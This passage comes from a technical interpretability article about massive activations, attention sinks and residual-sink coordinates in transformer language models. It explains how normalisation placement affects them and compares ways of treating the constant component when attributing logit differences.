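where n is the normalised input, u a direction of length 1 and λ a large number. Doubling the input's component along u quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same u but have different values of λ, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to the RMSNorm and MLP weights of one layer.

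The first token can attend only to itself, so attention there reduces to a fixed linear map, which moves almost any token towards u. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *House of Cards* (2024) found an exception in Mistral-7B, which has its massive activations at the first full stop unless the text opens with a special beginning-of-sequence token, although Sun, Chen and colleagues list the first token for that model too. The model and tokeniser are therefore worth checking before deciding which positions to exclude from an analysis.

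Massive activations at one token also create a constant vector at the others. The normalised vector at an affected token is nearly the same in every text, so its attention keys and values are too. Many heads send most of their attention to such a token, called an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, the sinks add nearly the same vector to each later token's attention output, which works like a learned bias even though Llama has no such parameter. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 a learned extra key and value, the model trained equally well and developed no massive activations.

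Their size depends heavily on where the norm is placed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens with different arrangements of the norm. DynamicTanh, in the last row, replaces the norm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately.

| Arrangement | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
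| RMSNorm before and after each sublayer | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The second arrangement resembles Trinity Large's, where the output norm limits how much a sublayer can write at once. The sinks survive in all three, so they don't depend on massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradients through the attention values similarly suppressed massive activations but left the sinks. Baroni and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 Medium, where the length of the first token's vector reaches about 3,600 in the original but stays between 300 and 500 without LayerNorm. The share of heads that act as sinks fell only from 55 to 45 percent.

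Massive activations may also make the tokens that carry them harder to change. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that RMSNorm scales a small change in its input by at most the largest gain divided by r. The same factor limits how much it scales gradients passing back through it during training. The paper suggests that attention sinks concentrate gradients on a few tokens and that massive activations then reduce those gradients. A large mean would also lower this limit in an RMSNorm model by raising r, but in a LayerNorm model the limit depends only on s.

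### Large coordinates with small gains

Massive activations affect a handful of tokens. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found coordinates that are large at nearly every token in recent models including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They call these coordinates residual sinks. GPT-OSS has them even though it uses learned attention sinks and has no massive activations.

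In one 24.6-billion-parameter model, coordinate 304 is consistently large, and its RMSNorm gain falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. The large coordinate raises the root mean square, so normalisation shrinks all the others, and the small gain then limits the coordinate's own direct effect. Qiu and colleagues point to an earlier case in the image generator StyleGAN, where large spikes controlled the strength of the rest of the signal through normalisation.

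For example, if one coordinate of a vector of width 4,096 is about 111 and the others have a root mean square of 1, the root mean square of the whole vector is about 2. RMSNorm divides by this value, so the large coordinate becomes about 55 and the others are typically about 0.5. A gain of 0.004 on the large coordinate then reduces it to 0.22, which is smaller than the typical size of the others.

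Writing k**1** with k = √3 has the same effect on the scale and adds the same length to the vector. But the gain acts on each coordinate separately, so one small gain entry suppresses coordinate 304 for every component behind that norm. Suppressing the mean direction would require every gain-folded row of every reading matrix to sum to zero. This may be why models use single coordinates for this purpose. A single coordinate works equally well with LayerNorm.

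Gain folding can hide these coordinates. After folding, column 304 of each reading matrix is close to zero, so the coordinate looks irrelevant from the weights alone, but deleting it would double the size of every other input in the example above.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need large residual-stream coordinates by capping them while training 2-billion-parameter models. Training diverged with a cap of 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. In a model with gated attention, which has few massive activations, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from disrupting attention.

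Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh raised the loss by 0.259, whereas in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' results in the table above, it slightly lowered perplexity. The learning rate is a likely reason. Qiu and colleagues' baseline used 0.0043, and their DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. Rescaling by large coordinates may matter mainly for training at high learning rates, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why it helps.

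### How to treat the constant part

After splitting a residual vector into a constant part c_0 and a remainder v, an analyst can list c_0 as its own component, subtract it with the scale frozen, or subtract it and recompute the scale. These three methods give different numbers in an RMSNorm model. The table again uses c_0 = (2, 0, 0, 2) and v = (1, 1, −1, −1), with the logit-difference direction w = (0, 2, −1, 1).

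| Quantity | Token with c_0 + v | Token with c_0 + 2v |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of c_0 | 1.155 | 0.816 |
| Contribution of the remainder | 1.155 | 1.633 |
| Total logit difference | 2.309 | 2.449 |
| After subtracting c_0, scale frozen | 1.155 | 1.633 |
| After subtracting c_0, scale recomputed | 2 | 2 |

Listing the constant part, c_0, separately accounts for the prediction as the model made it. The contributions add up to the logit difference, and c_0 contributes half of it at the first token. This is the safest default, since the other results can be calculated from it if the scale is also recorded. If c_0 comes from averages, it is the sum of every component's average output, and each component's remaining contribution is its deviation from that average.

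Subtracting c_0 with the scale frozen correctly shows how a token differs from the average token. But it leaves out the first row of the table, so the contributions fall short of the model's logit difference by w · c_0 / r. This shortfall varies with the token even though c_0 is constant.

Recomputing the scale gives the output the model would produce if c_0 were missing at the final norm. Here both tokens give 2, because without c_0 their vectors differ only in length. This correctly describes the effect of deleting c_0, but it would be misleading as a description of how the two tokens differ in the original model. Deleting c_0 from an earlier layer would also change what later layers compute, so it requires rerunning the rest of the model.

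In a LayerNorm model, c_0 contributes nothing to the logit difference at the first token, because w · (1, −1, −1, 1) is zero. With the scale frozen, the total is 1.414 with or without c_0, but recomputing the scale after removing c_0 still raises the total to 2. Mean subtraction therefore doesn't remove the need to choose how to treat the constant part, unless that part is a multiple of the all-ones vector **1**, in which case every choice gives the same result.

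With RMSNorm, subtracting m**1** has the same effect on a neuron's input as centring the reading weights if the scale is frozen, or centring the writing weights if the scale is recomputed. Unlike either subtraction, listing m**1** as a component accounts for the whole input.

Measuring an entropy neuron's effect requires recomputing the normalisation scale, because the effect nearly vanishes when the scale is frozen. The usual test replaces the neuron's activation with its average instead of zero, which keeps its constant contribution to the scale and removes only the part that varies with the text.

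The difference between zeroing a value and fixing it at its average also matters for massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed these activations in the layer where they first appear, Llama-2-7B's perplexity became infinite, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on WikiText. Setting them to their averages left both models' WikiText perplexity unchanged, and zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Subtracting massive activations before running the rest of the model therefore breaks the model being studied.

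Late sublayers cancel the massive activations by writing almost equal values with the opposite sign. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this happens in sublayer 62 of 64 in Llama-2-7B and in the last sublayer in Llama-3-8B. Attribution at the final norm can therefore show two huge, opposite contributions at the first token, which it makes sense to combine into one row. A logit lens applied between the two writes would mostly show the massive activations.

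Tokens that carry massive activations can distort the mean activation. In Llama-2-7B, a value of 2,557 at the first token adds 20 to one coordinate of the mean over 128-token texts, but only 0.6 over 4,096-token texts. Both are larger than the median magnitude of about 0.2. A mean that will be subtracted from ordinary tokens should therefore exclude these tokens, or the result will depend on text length.
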